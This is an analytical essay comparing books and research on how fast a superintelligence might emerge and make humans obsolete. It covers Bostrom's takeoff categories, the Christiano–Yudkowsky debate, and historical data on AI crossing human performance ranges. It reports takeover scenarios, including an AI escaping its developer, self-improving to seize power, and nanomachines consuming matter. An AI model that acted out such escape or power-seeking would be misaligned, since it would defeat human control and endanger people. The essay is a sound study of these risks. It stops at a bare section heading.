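# Books that argue superintelligence would quickly make humans obsolete, and how readers judge their claims about speed

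## What the books claim, and what "fast" means

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Mathematicians have speculated about such machines since the 1950s. In the late 1980s, books began to forecast that AI would far surpass people some time after matching them, and that people would then lose their role in the work and decisions that shape the world. The best known of these books are Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Writers on the subject call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the *takeoff*, and much of the argument over the books is about how long it would last.

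The length of the transition matters because it limits what people could do. Governments could watch, make mistakes and correct them over thirty years, but over a weekend they could rely only on safeguards already in place. Most of these books don't predict a transition that fast, at least not explicitly, despite their reputation for doing so. Several give no figure at all.

### Good's 1965 argument

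Most of these books rely on an argument that the British statistician Irving John Good published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

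Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which most people who quote the paragraph leave out. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter from his 2013 book. Barrat also found that Good had changed his mind. The 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but in a 1998 biographical note Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

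That reversal concerned the outcome. Good had little to take back about speed, because his famous paragraph gives no duration. It also leaves out what later writers call the takeoff, since it starts with a machine that already far surpasses every human. On the step from human level to ultraintelligence, he offered only a guess about cost. If engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, he thought, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. An earlier essay, Good (1962), makes a similar estimate. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but "the baby Newton and better" would cost only a small percentage more than the baby. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good didn't say how long the education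 would take.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which is some evidence about his sense of timing but not about how quickly one machine would lead to the next.

Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a remark that *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists among the forerunners of Good's argument. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) restates that argument so that the machines begin only smart enough to make themselves smarter, and then leave human intelligence behind "quickly". Good's 1965 paragraph has neither the word "quickly" nor the lower starting point, though his 1962 essay does start from something like a Newton. Both changes are defensible, but they are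 the part of the argument that needs evidence, and a reader who reads the restatement first may attribute them to Good's short deduction.

### The books and the speeds they state

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that the falling price of computation would bring robots of human intelligence within about fifty years, and that these descendants of human minds would eventually succeed their makers. He didn't say how long the takeoff would last. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum where much of this debate took place, lists Moravec among the writers who prefer a takeoff of years or decades because it would be safer and easier to engineer, but that preference doesn't show how fast he expected takeoff to be.

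The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives dates much more readily. He expects human-level AI by 2029, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he set 2045 for what he calls the Singularity, when technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. By then, machines with access to their own design would be improving themselves faster and faster. He bases this on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he keeps the date and reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, a doubling roughly every sixteen months.

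Kurzweil predicts fast but continuous change, and he does not expect it to make humans obsolete. He writes that people will connect their brains to AI and so "enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". Kurzweil (2005) describes the redesign of the human body in the 2030s and 2040s as gradual. It is unclear exactly what happens in 2045. He bases the date on computing power, and expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts asks why the events he predicts for the early 2030s would not already count as a profound and disruptive transformation.

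Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) is the book that describes a takeoff measured in hours. In its first chapter, an AI nicknamed the Busy Child rewrites its own program. Each rewrite takes "just minutes" and adds 3 percent to its intelligence, and in two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. These numbers are consistent, since a thousandfold increase takes about 234 rounds at 3 percent each, or one round every twelve minutes for 48 hours. But the story assumes that the 234th improvement comes as easily as the first. If each gain were a hundredth smaller than the last (3 percent, then 2.97, and so on), the machine would level off at just under twenty times its starting intelligence, however long it ran. Barrat is far less exact about the date, which he puts at "someday soon, perhaps within your lifetime".

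Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was more guarded than his reputation. He sorts takeoffs by duration alone:

- A **fast** takeoff lasts minutes to days.
- A **moderate** takeoff lasts months to years.
- A **slow** takeoff lasts decades to centuries.

According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely but that a slow one can't be ruled out. He reasons from the ratio between the effort going into a system and the difficulty of improving it. A takeoff of ten minutes and one of five years would both fit his conclusion, though the second is more than 250,000 times as long. At least one early reader mentioned only the fast end of this range and shortened it, writing in a September 2014 review on the website Fourmilab that the explosion would take perhaps "seconds to hours", which is shorter than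 Bostrom's own fast category.

The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which a program redesigns itself repeatedly within a day, but its owners take much longer to turn their lead into power over the world. The story illustrates one possibility, and in his main argument Tegmark treats the speed of takeoff as an open question.

Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, make the conditional claim stated in their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the result of building a superintelligence is easy to predict, but the date is not. They use a story about an AI that escapes its developer as an illustration, and they give no figure for the speed of the takeoff. Yudkowsky's earlier writing put much more emphasis on suddenness. The LessWrong entry records two of his reasons: large "overhangs", meaning stocks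 of unused resources that a new AI could exploit at once, and the small genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans, which made a very large difference in ability.

Commercial competition is more prominent in the most recent books. Barrat returned to the subject in *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025). According to the Next Big Idea Club's summary, things "could escalate quickly" once AI can do nearly any task a human can, with no duration given. Kirkus Reviews describes rapid self-improvement amid fierce rivalry between OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Publishers Weekly highlights Barrat's claim that generative AI could "eventually" give rise to a superintelligence a million times more intelligent than people, a figure that measures its intelligence rather than how fast it would arrive. In Barrat's account, rivalry explains why companies hurry toward the explosion without safeguards,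 but the explosion itself still does the damage.

*Obsolete* (2026), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, relies more on competition. Its subtitle describes a trillion-dollar race "to Replace Us". On the book's site, Lovely asks whether AI is a bubble or "humanity's last invention", an echo of Good, but doesn't say how long a takeoff would last. An argument about commercial replacement doesn't need that figure, because employers can replace workers one occupation at a time with machines that are good enough and cheap enough but well short of superintelligence.

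| Book | Speed the author states | Cause of the speed | Position on a sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988) | Human-level robots in about 50 years; no takeoff length | Cheaper computing | Makes no case for one |
| Kurzweil (2005) and Kurzweil (2024) | Human level by 2029, Singularity about 2045 | Each technology helps to design the next | Expects steady acceleration, with people merging into it |
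| Barrat (2013) | A thousand times human intelligence in two days | AI rewriting its own program | Puts one at the center |
| Bostrom (2014) | Minutes to years likely, decades possible | More effort, with difficulty steady or falling | Allows one; thinks fast or moderate likely |
| Tegmark (2017) | One day, in a fictional tale | AI redesigning itself | Allows one |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | No figure | Machine advantages over brains, self-improvement among them | Allows one |
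| Barrat (2025) | "Quickly" | Self-improvement, with companies racing | Warns of one |
| Lovely (2026) | No figure | Commercial race | Expects replacement through competition |

### Four quantities that readers confuse

People who agree that "AI will be fast" may mean any of four different things, and settling one leaves the others largely open. They may mean the *timeline*, which is the date by which AI reaches a given level, or how long the takeoff lasts. They may also mean a *discontinuity*, which is a jump in ability far above the earlier trend. The fourth meaning is the delay between the arrival of superintelligence and human *obsolescence*, the state in which humans are no longer needed for, or in control of, the work and decisions that shape the world.

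A takeoff can be fast without any sudden jump. Suppose a laboratory tests its best AI every day on a scale where 100 is a skilled human and 1,000 is superintelligence, and the score has grown by about 26 percent a day for weeks. It is 1 on May 12, 10 on May 22, 100 on June 1 and 1,000 on June 11. The AI goes from skilled human to superintelligence in ten days, yet no day's result departs from the trend, and someone who plotted the scores through late May could have predicted the date. Barrat's Busy Child also improves at a constant rate, in its case 3 percent. Both cases are frightening because the growth is so fast, and its smoothness is little comfort if the whole rise happens within a month.

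Now suppose that AI gains only one point a year on the same scale and doesn't reach 100 until 2090. Then a small team finds a missing idea, and the score rises from 100 to 1,000 overnight. AI arrives late in this case, but takeoff takes less than a day and equals nine hundred years of progress at the old rate. People who pointed out in the 2080s how slowly AI was improving would have been right about the timeline but badly wrong about the takeoff.

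The quantities influence one another. If AI that is still below human level can already help with AI research, progress speeds up before anything reaches human level. This makes the takeoff less of a break with what came before, but it also brings the arrival date forward. This is one reason *gradualism*, the view that weaker but already powerful AI will change the world before superintelligence exists, should not reassure anyone who is mainly worried about having too few years to prepare.

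The delay before obsolescence gets the least attention, perhaps because several of the stories make it so short. Barrat imagines a superintelligence that uses self-copying molecular machines to take matter apart. Each copy takes a minute and a half, there are 68 billion machines after ten hours, and they would outweigh the Earth near the end of the second day. These figures are inconsistent. Reaching 68 billion takes 36 doublings, which would last only 54 minutes at a minute and a half each. For it to take ten hours, each copy would have to take nearly seventeen minutes. The error hardly affects Barrat's point, but it suggests that little of the story depends on its numbers. The Fourmilab review gives a slower precedent. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and only 2 million by the early 1950s. Engines did the horses' work better, but replacing the horses still took more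 than a generation.

### Whose "fast"?

Sources also define the terms differently. The LessWrong entry divides takeoffs into soft ones, which last years or decades, and hard ones, which last "minutes, days, or months". A five-month takeoff is therefore hard on LessWrong but moderate in Bostrom's book. The entry also calls a hard takeoff abrupt and local, so the term implies a discontinuity and a single system pulling ahead of the rest, as well as a short duration. In a textbook by the French AI safety center CeSIA, a fast takeoff takes perhaps days or even hours. In a slow one, economic output might grow by 10 to 30 percent a year before accelerating further. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year in recent decades, so even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth at roughly three to ten times the recent rate.

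Bostrom's scale measures only how long a takeoff lasts, not whether progress is smooth or how many companies are making it. Keeping those questions separate makes the books much easier to compare. The scale does have gaps, since a six-week takeoff falls between fast and moderate, and Kurzweil's sixteen years from human-level AI to the Singularity don't fit clearly into either moderate or slow.

### From human-level AI to obsolete humans

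Put together, the case that superintelligence would quickly make humans obsolete runs through a chain of steps:

1. AI reaches the *human range*, the span of ability between a weak human performer and the best one, in the kinds of work that matter.
2. It crosses that range and comes out above the best humans, without a long stay in between.
3. It takes over the research that produces better AI, and each improvement helps with the next. This is *recursive self-improvement*, and an intelligence explosion is the rapidly accelerating growth that would follow if the improvements kept coming.
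4. The growth continues until AI is superintelligent, before hardware, experiments or harder problems bring it to a halt.
5. Superior ability turns into power: money, control of machines and infrastructure, influence over people.
6. All this happens with so little warning that people fail to stop it or steer it.
7. Humans become obsolete, and on the darker accounts extinct.

The authors rely on different links in the chain. Good's paragraph is about the third and fourth, and he treated the second as a matter of doubling the budget. Barrat's first book needs nearly the whole chain and has it play out in days. Kurzweil accepts the chain as far as superintelligence but rejects the rest, because in his account the people at the end are partly machines themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares focus mostly on what a superintelligence would do with its power, so their argument depends less on how quickly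 AI reaches that point. If companies keep replacing workers because it is profitable, as in the race that Lovely describes, humans could become obsolete without an intelligence explosion. There would then be plenty of warning, but it would be hard to get competing firms to act on it.

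## How quickly AI might pass through the human range

Most of the books assume that AI will pass quickly through the range of human ability on its way to superintelligence. Much of the argument for this goes back to a drawing.

### The line from village idiot to Einstein

In everyday life, intelligence seems to run from a "village idiot" at the bottom to Einstein at the top. Yudkowsky used to draw that line in his lectures, then a longer one with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all close together near the left end and most of the line to their right. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he argues that people misjudge the scale because they only deal with other people. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, their genes may differ only in minor ways, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. Bostrom printed a similar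 diagram in *Superintelligence*.

If AI moves along this line at a steady pace, it would take a long time to get from mouse to village idiot and very little time to get from there to Einstein. To people watching, it would look hopeless for decades and ordinary only briefly before it surpassed them all.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". He was objecting to how little room Yudkowsky had left between Einstein and everyone else, which is the distance an AI would have to cover. Yudkowsky put the objection down to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction and expected to find a brain the size of a planet on the right. But such a brain would only show that there is plenty of room above Einstein.

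How long AI takes to cross the human range also depends on how fast it improves. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but the year it rises from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, it transforms society. Growth of 10 percent a year would be just as smooth, but the rise from 66 to 200 would take nearly twelve years.

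Another problem with reading a time off the diagram is that Yudkowsky's line measures how far apart two brain designs are, while a forecast depends on how much more work it takes to build a machine like Einstein than one like the village idiot. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* treats these as separate questions and argues that the similarity of human brains is weak evidence about the amount of work. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but it doesn't follow that the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. New harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if a better brain were very hard to design. At the extreme, a brain-dead person often has much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, but an engineer who had matched the first wouldn't necessarily be close to matching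 the second.

When AI Impacts looked at performance instead of anatomy, the human range seemed wide. A 1957 study found that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes the diagram because the median practitioner of many mental tasks is much closer to a complete beginner than to the best. These gaps reflect training and motivation as well as talent, and AI Impacts doesn't draw a firm conclusion from them about the pace of AI, but they make it hard to treat the diagram as a measurement.

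According to AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, the narrow-band argument predicts that an AI would not spend years "employable but cognitively limited". Commercial language models have since spent several years in roughly that condition.

### Speed, copies and shared learning

Machines might still get through a wide range quickly, because they have advantages that no brain has, the simplest of which is speed. In a 2013 paper that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Yudkowsky considers minds that run a million times as fast as human ones. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and as much thinking as would fit between Socrates's birth and Turing's death in just under 21 hours. He uses this example mainly because it is easy to calculate with. He expects better thinking to matter more than faster thinking, and at such speeds most of the time would go to waiting for experiments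 and new hardware.

Copying is another reason AI might pass through the human range quickly. A human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, but once a company has trained a model that works as well as an engineer, it can run as many copies as its computers will hold. Yudkowsky adds that an AI could branch off versions of itself and experiment on them, which people can't do with their own brains. Learning is also easier to share because the copies have the same internal settings. Developers who improve one can install the improvement in all the others, whereas an experienced surgeon has to train each successor from the beginning.

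All of this increases the amount of work that AI at a given level of ability can do, but it does less to raise that level. A million copies of a mediocre physicist would do a lot of routine calculation, but it isn't obvious that together they would match one Einstein. The copies would help AI pass through the human range faster if they could build better AI, and that depends on how well self-improvement works, however wide the human range is.

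### The step from chimpanzees to humans

Evolution is the nearest thing to a precedent for crossing into general intelligence, and Yudkowsky relies on it heavily. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about seven million years ago, which is recent compared with the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period. An Astral Codex Ten post calculates that the same fraction of AI's history since the mid-1950s would be about one year, though it calls the comparison forced. As the post presents the argument, the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each multiplied the number of neurons by about four. The first step made little difference to the world, while the second brought language, mathematics and eventually nuclear weapons. If AI development has a similar step, developers could enlarge their systems several times for modest gains, then enlarge them once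 more by the same factor and get something of a different kind.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent tools. Their talent for technology was a by-product that had never been under much pressure to improve, so it isn't very surprising that small changes to the brain could improve it enormously. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, and they will pick up easy gains in usefulness as they go. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its revenue would leap when it hired one, but companies that care about profit rarely overlook such a large gain.

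Christiano expects AI to follow the usual pattern of technology, in which people can build a slightly worse version of a thing before the thing itself. A slightly worse version of an overwhelmingly powerful AI would still be very powerful, so the world should already be changing fast when the stronger one arrives. Astral Codex Ten found this argument convincing enough to give the chimpanzee analogy little weight.

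### Christiano's test

Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output to make the disagreement concrete. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He expects the same order at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

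"Slow" is a misleading name for a takeoff that passes this test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, works through a case in which AI can do everything that human workers do and its output triples every year. When AI produces about 1 percent as much as people do, total output is close to one unit, counting human output as one. Four years later, AI matches human output and the total has doubled to two units, with a little help from growth in human output. Over the next year, AI reaches 300 percent of human output and the total doubles to four units, the first time it has doubled within a year. The takeoff counts as slow because the four-year doubling came first, although AI went from almost nothing to three times human output in five years.

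If AI output grew tenfold every year, the answer would be the opposite. The economy would double in the year that AI output rose from an eighth of human output to ten eighths, but in the four years before that, AI would have added only about 12 percent to the total. The dividing line is near a tripling every year, which would already leave governments little time to adjust.

### Yudkowsky's answer in 2021

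Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in writing, starting with Yudkowsky's line-by-line comments on Christiano's essay. Yudkowsky rejected the essay's picture of a fast takeoff, in which economic growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone.

He accepted that weaker systems would come first but denied that their effects would be proportional to how nearly complete they were. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology that humans have but less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the pile was almost critical and produced almost nothing. He asked where to find the cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, had nearly all of its ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions.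 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength.

Yudkowsky also doubted that useful AI would show up in economic statistics in time. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that did it in an hour would change little. A company with a working self-driving car would still need permission to put it on the road. This objection weakens the test more than Christiano's underlying view. Very capable AI could exist for years before superintelligence, as Christiano expects, and output might never double in four years because regulators and customers were slow to accept it.

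On chimpanzees, he granted that the path should look somewhat different when developers select for generality. But he thought Christiano had shown only that the circumstances differ, and had then presumed that progress would be smooth. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet the same brains could also build nuclear power plants. So a fairly small change in design can make a mind capable in many fields at once, and an AI developer might come across such a change.

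Large networks trained by gradient descent, a method that makes a long series of small corrections, learn shallow patterns across many subjects, and he allowed that such systems might follow a path somewhat more like Christiano's. The leading language models since then have been of this type. They became useful to paying customers while still making mistakes that no competent adult would make, which is the order Christiano predicted. Christiano's economic test remains unresolved because world output has not come close to doubling in four years.

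### How long machines took in games

Both men were arguing by analogy, but in games machines have already crossed the human range, so there is a record of how long it took. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program appeared around 1957 and played at the level of a human beginner, about 800 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. AI Impacts uses a stricter standard, by which the crossing took 49 years and ended in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above any that a human has held.

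The ratings also show no sign that chess programs began improving much faster once they passed the best human. Programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 points a year from then until 2020, when the best one was rated 3558. The early figures are rough because they come from an unsourced graph in one of Moravec's books.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, judges that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987 and better than every human in 2017, so the crossing took at least 30 years. The last part was abrupt. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that programs went from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, in about six months. Someone who began paying attention in 2015 would have seen only this fast final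 stage of a much longer process.

AI Impacts collected several more cases, including the video game StarCraft in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) and photo labeling in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
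| Draughts | Respectable amateur, 1952 | World class, 1994 | About 40 |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | At least 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional | About 21 |
| Labeling photographs | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 |
| The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Lower champion level | Above the best champion, 2011 | 2 to 3 |

Chess programs did nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky's diagram shows. The first ones that could play a full game were already as good as a beginner, and programs then stayed within the human range for half a century. With photographs, machines took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. A likely reason for the difference is that everyone is already an expert at seeing, so training adds little, whereas an untrained chess player is near the bottom of what is possible. If that is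 right, the diagram should be most accurate for abilities that nearly all people share, such as using language and common sense, and least accurate for specialized skills that require study.

The dates also depend on how fast computers were improving and how much people were spending. For most of those 49 years, chess programmers had little money or computing power by present standards. AI Impacts warns that past crossings are a poorer guide if future progress happens differently, for example through AI that improves itself.

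### How often technologies jump

Crossing times can hide jumps, so AI Impacts also looked for jumps directly. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), researchers picked technologies that seemed likely to have advanced suddenly and gathered historical data on 38 trends. They extended each trend forward and counted how many years early a new record had arrived. In their example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five, so they record a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a jump "large" if it was worth at least a century of progress, and "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

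AI Impacts found ten events in history that produced large and robust jumps, and 12 of its 38 trends (32 percent) contained at least one. It treats that share as an upper bound because of how it chose the trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count on LessWrong, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumed that about a third of those would meet the AI Impacts standard, which would lower the rate to 8 percent.

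The AI trends in the study were smooth. Chess ratings between 1984 and 2018 never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current wave of AI, was not a jump of that size either, although the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

The causes of the ten jumps are more informative than the count. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them. Over a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from about half to twice that of TNT, and in 1945 the atomic bomb raised it to about 4,500 times. That jump depended on newly discovered physics and a huge, sudden investment. The jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings in 1919 had a more ordinary explanation. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best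 ocean liner, because aircraft had been getting faster for years but lacked the range to cross. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the speed of crossings rose by all of those gains at once. If the Wright brothers' 1903 machine had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

Some of these jumps were predictable. Anyone who plotted the range and speed of rockets in the 1950s could have seen that the first one to cross the Atlantic would be far faster than any airplane.

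The study bears on whether AI will depart from its trend, and much less on how fast the trend itself is.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Language models have gone furthest beyond people in mathematics, where their progress is also easy to date. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that in the autumn of 2021 every AI system struggled with simple elementary-school word problems. A little later, according to djbinder (2026) in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, people were mocking the leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, level with the world's best high-school students. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous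 open problem in mathematics.

Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that by August 1, OpenAI had solved ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. On October 6 it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI fully solved 63 percent of the problems and settled special cases of another 27 percent. A typical result took about three hours of computing, which they put very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

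The October results covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. Leech and colleagues put at least three of them at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in the subject. AI also appears to be good at more than finding counterexamples, which made up only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 percent. Including other work from the same few months, djbinder describes dozens of problems solved by AI or by people who relied on it heavily.

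AI took about five years to pass through the human range in mathematics, after 65 years of AI research. Models took around four years to get from elementary-school problems to an Olympiad gold medal, and only about one more to solve problems that had defeated professionals for a decade. This looks much more like Yudkowsky's line than the chess record does, because AI spent a long time below the human range and a short time within it. It still took years to pass through that range, and anyone interested could follow each stage.

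The October release also illustrates Yudkowsky's point that smooth progress can have sudden effects. Results on 372 open problems came out in a single day, though the models' ability may have been rising smoothly. Because open problems are ones nobody has solved, a model that is slightly too weak solves none of them, while a somewhat better one may solve dozens.

None of this has shown up in economic output. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected the ideas to find some eventually. AI can therefore go from human to superhuman performance in a field without changing economic output, which Christiano's test relies on. AI may also cross the human range unusually quickly in mathematics, because computers can check proofs, which gives developers a reliable training signal that is easy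 to obtain, and nobody has to run a clinical trial or get a permit.

### No single crossing point

Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt from early 2026, took an Olympiad gold as a good baseline for what the best models could do. Models passed that baseline within months, but their abilities stayed uneven. OpenAI's model got results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9 percent. Failing at the rest hardly makes it worse than a human mathematician, since no human had solved them either, but it shows that success on one problem is weak evidence of success on the next.

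AI's uneven ability across different kinds of work is a bigger problem for the diagram. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, observes that talk of exponentially growing intelligence assumes all intelligences can be ranked along one line, since otherwise there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis. The distance from village idiot to Einstein depends on the same assumption. AI passed the best humans at chess in 2006, at Go in 2017 and at solving open mathematical problems in 2026, but none of those is the date it became as intelligent as a person.

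One alternative is to measure the share of human work that AI can do. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that takes this approach. Weighting jobs by their economic value, he estimates that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of them to all of them, and less than another year to become significantly superhuman. On this measure, AI passes through the human range gradually over several years, with no single moment at which it matches humans.

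This makes it less likely that AI will become superhuman before anybody notices that it is nearly human, because everyone can see it overtake people at some abilities first. Particular jobs could still change suddenly. Most jobs need several abilities at once, and an AI that far exceeds people in nine of them but is very bad at the tenth can't do the job by itself. When developers fix the tenth, the AI goes from unusable to superhuman without ever having been an average employee, much as aircraft did on the Atlantic route once they had the range. The job that matters most to the books' argument is AI research, and AI companies have a strong incentive to find out which abilities AI still lacks there.

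## Bostrom's formula for the speed of takeoff

Once AI can do AI research, its rate of improvement depends on how much work goes into it and how hard the next improvement is. In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes this as a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort put into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort, so an hour from an excellent engineer counts for more than an hour from a poor one. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. If a team doubles its effort while each gain becomes twice as hard to achieve, the system keeps improving at the same rate.

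Bostrom admits that nothing on the scale of a takeoff has ever happened within a few years, let alone a few hours. The nearest parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took decades at least. He still argues that a takeoff would probably be explosive, because effort would rise once AI reached human level and recalcitrance might fall.

### Effort and the crossover

The effort comes from the AI itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world, including the companies that make its chips. Early on, people supply nearly all of it. Bostrom expects the project to attract more money and staff when the AI reaches human level. Later the AI may reach the *crossover*, beyond which its own work improves it more than everyone else's work does. Each gain in ability then also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

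Extra money does not always buy faster progress. *Superintelligence 6* compares funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of the technologies' performance, and finds surprisingly little connection. The guide also works out how far an ordinary company is from the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spend half a percent of their working time on searches. This saves 0.05 percent of their time, so Google makes its next improvement about 0.05 percent faster. An AI that does research would help its developers far more than that, but to reach the crossover it would have to contribute more to its own improvement than all the people whose chips, electricity and ideas it still depends on.

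### Why improvement might get easier

Recalcitrance can fall as well as rise. Bostrom illustrates this with a jigsaw puzzle, in which the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because there are few places left to put them. He gives several reasons why AI might be easy to improve around human level, most of which involve unused resources, which he calls overhangs.

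Bostrom describes a hardware overhang. If the first human-level AI ran on a personal computer, its owners could run thousands of copies for about a million dollars, and custom chips might add another factor of ten to a hundred. He also describes a content overhang. He imagines an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads as fast as the software of his day, which could process 500 million web pages. It would know less than an adult but think much faster, so it might be about as capable as a person overall. Within a few weeks it could read the whole Library of Congress and become at least weakly superintelligent. He also mentions ready-made improvements to algorithms, though he thinks this kind of overhang is less likely.

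A missing insight could have an even more sudden effect. If everything else is in place and one idea is holding AI back, the AI could go from below human level to far above it when somebody has the idea. Progress might also be hidden. Bostrom describes an AI with a set of specialized tricks and a general reasoning system that is improving quickly but is still worse than the tricks. Nobody sees any progress until the general system overtakes the tricks, and then the whole AI improves at the general system's pace. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* objects that this example shows how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but gives no reason to think that recalcitrance would be low.

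The content overhang has largely gone. Another commenter in that 2014 discussion asked why an AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Developers have since trained language models on a large share of all public text while the models were still far below human level at most tasks. The leading models also run in huge data centers, so nobody can multiply their hardware a thousandfold for a million dollars. Bostrom foresaw this possibility and gave it as a reason why a slow takeoff couldn't be excluded. Some hardware overhang remains, because training a large model takes far more computing than running it. A company that has just finished training one has enough machines to run many copies.

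Overhangs also run out. An AI would improve by reading the Library of Congress, but only once, and any further improvement would have to come from its own research.

### The mathematics of the feedback

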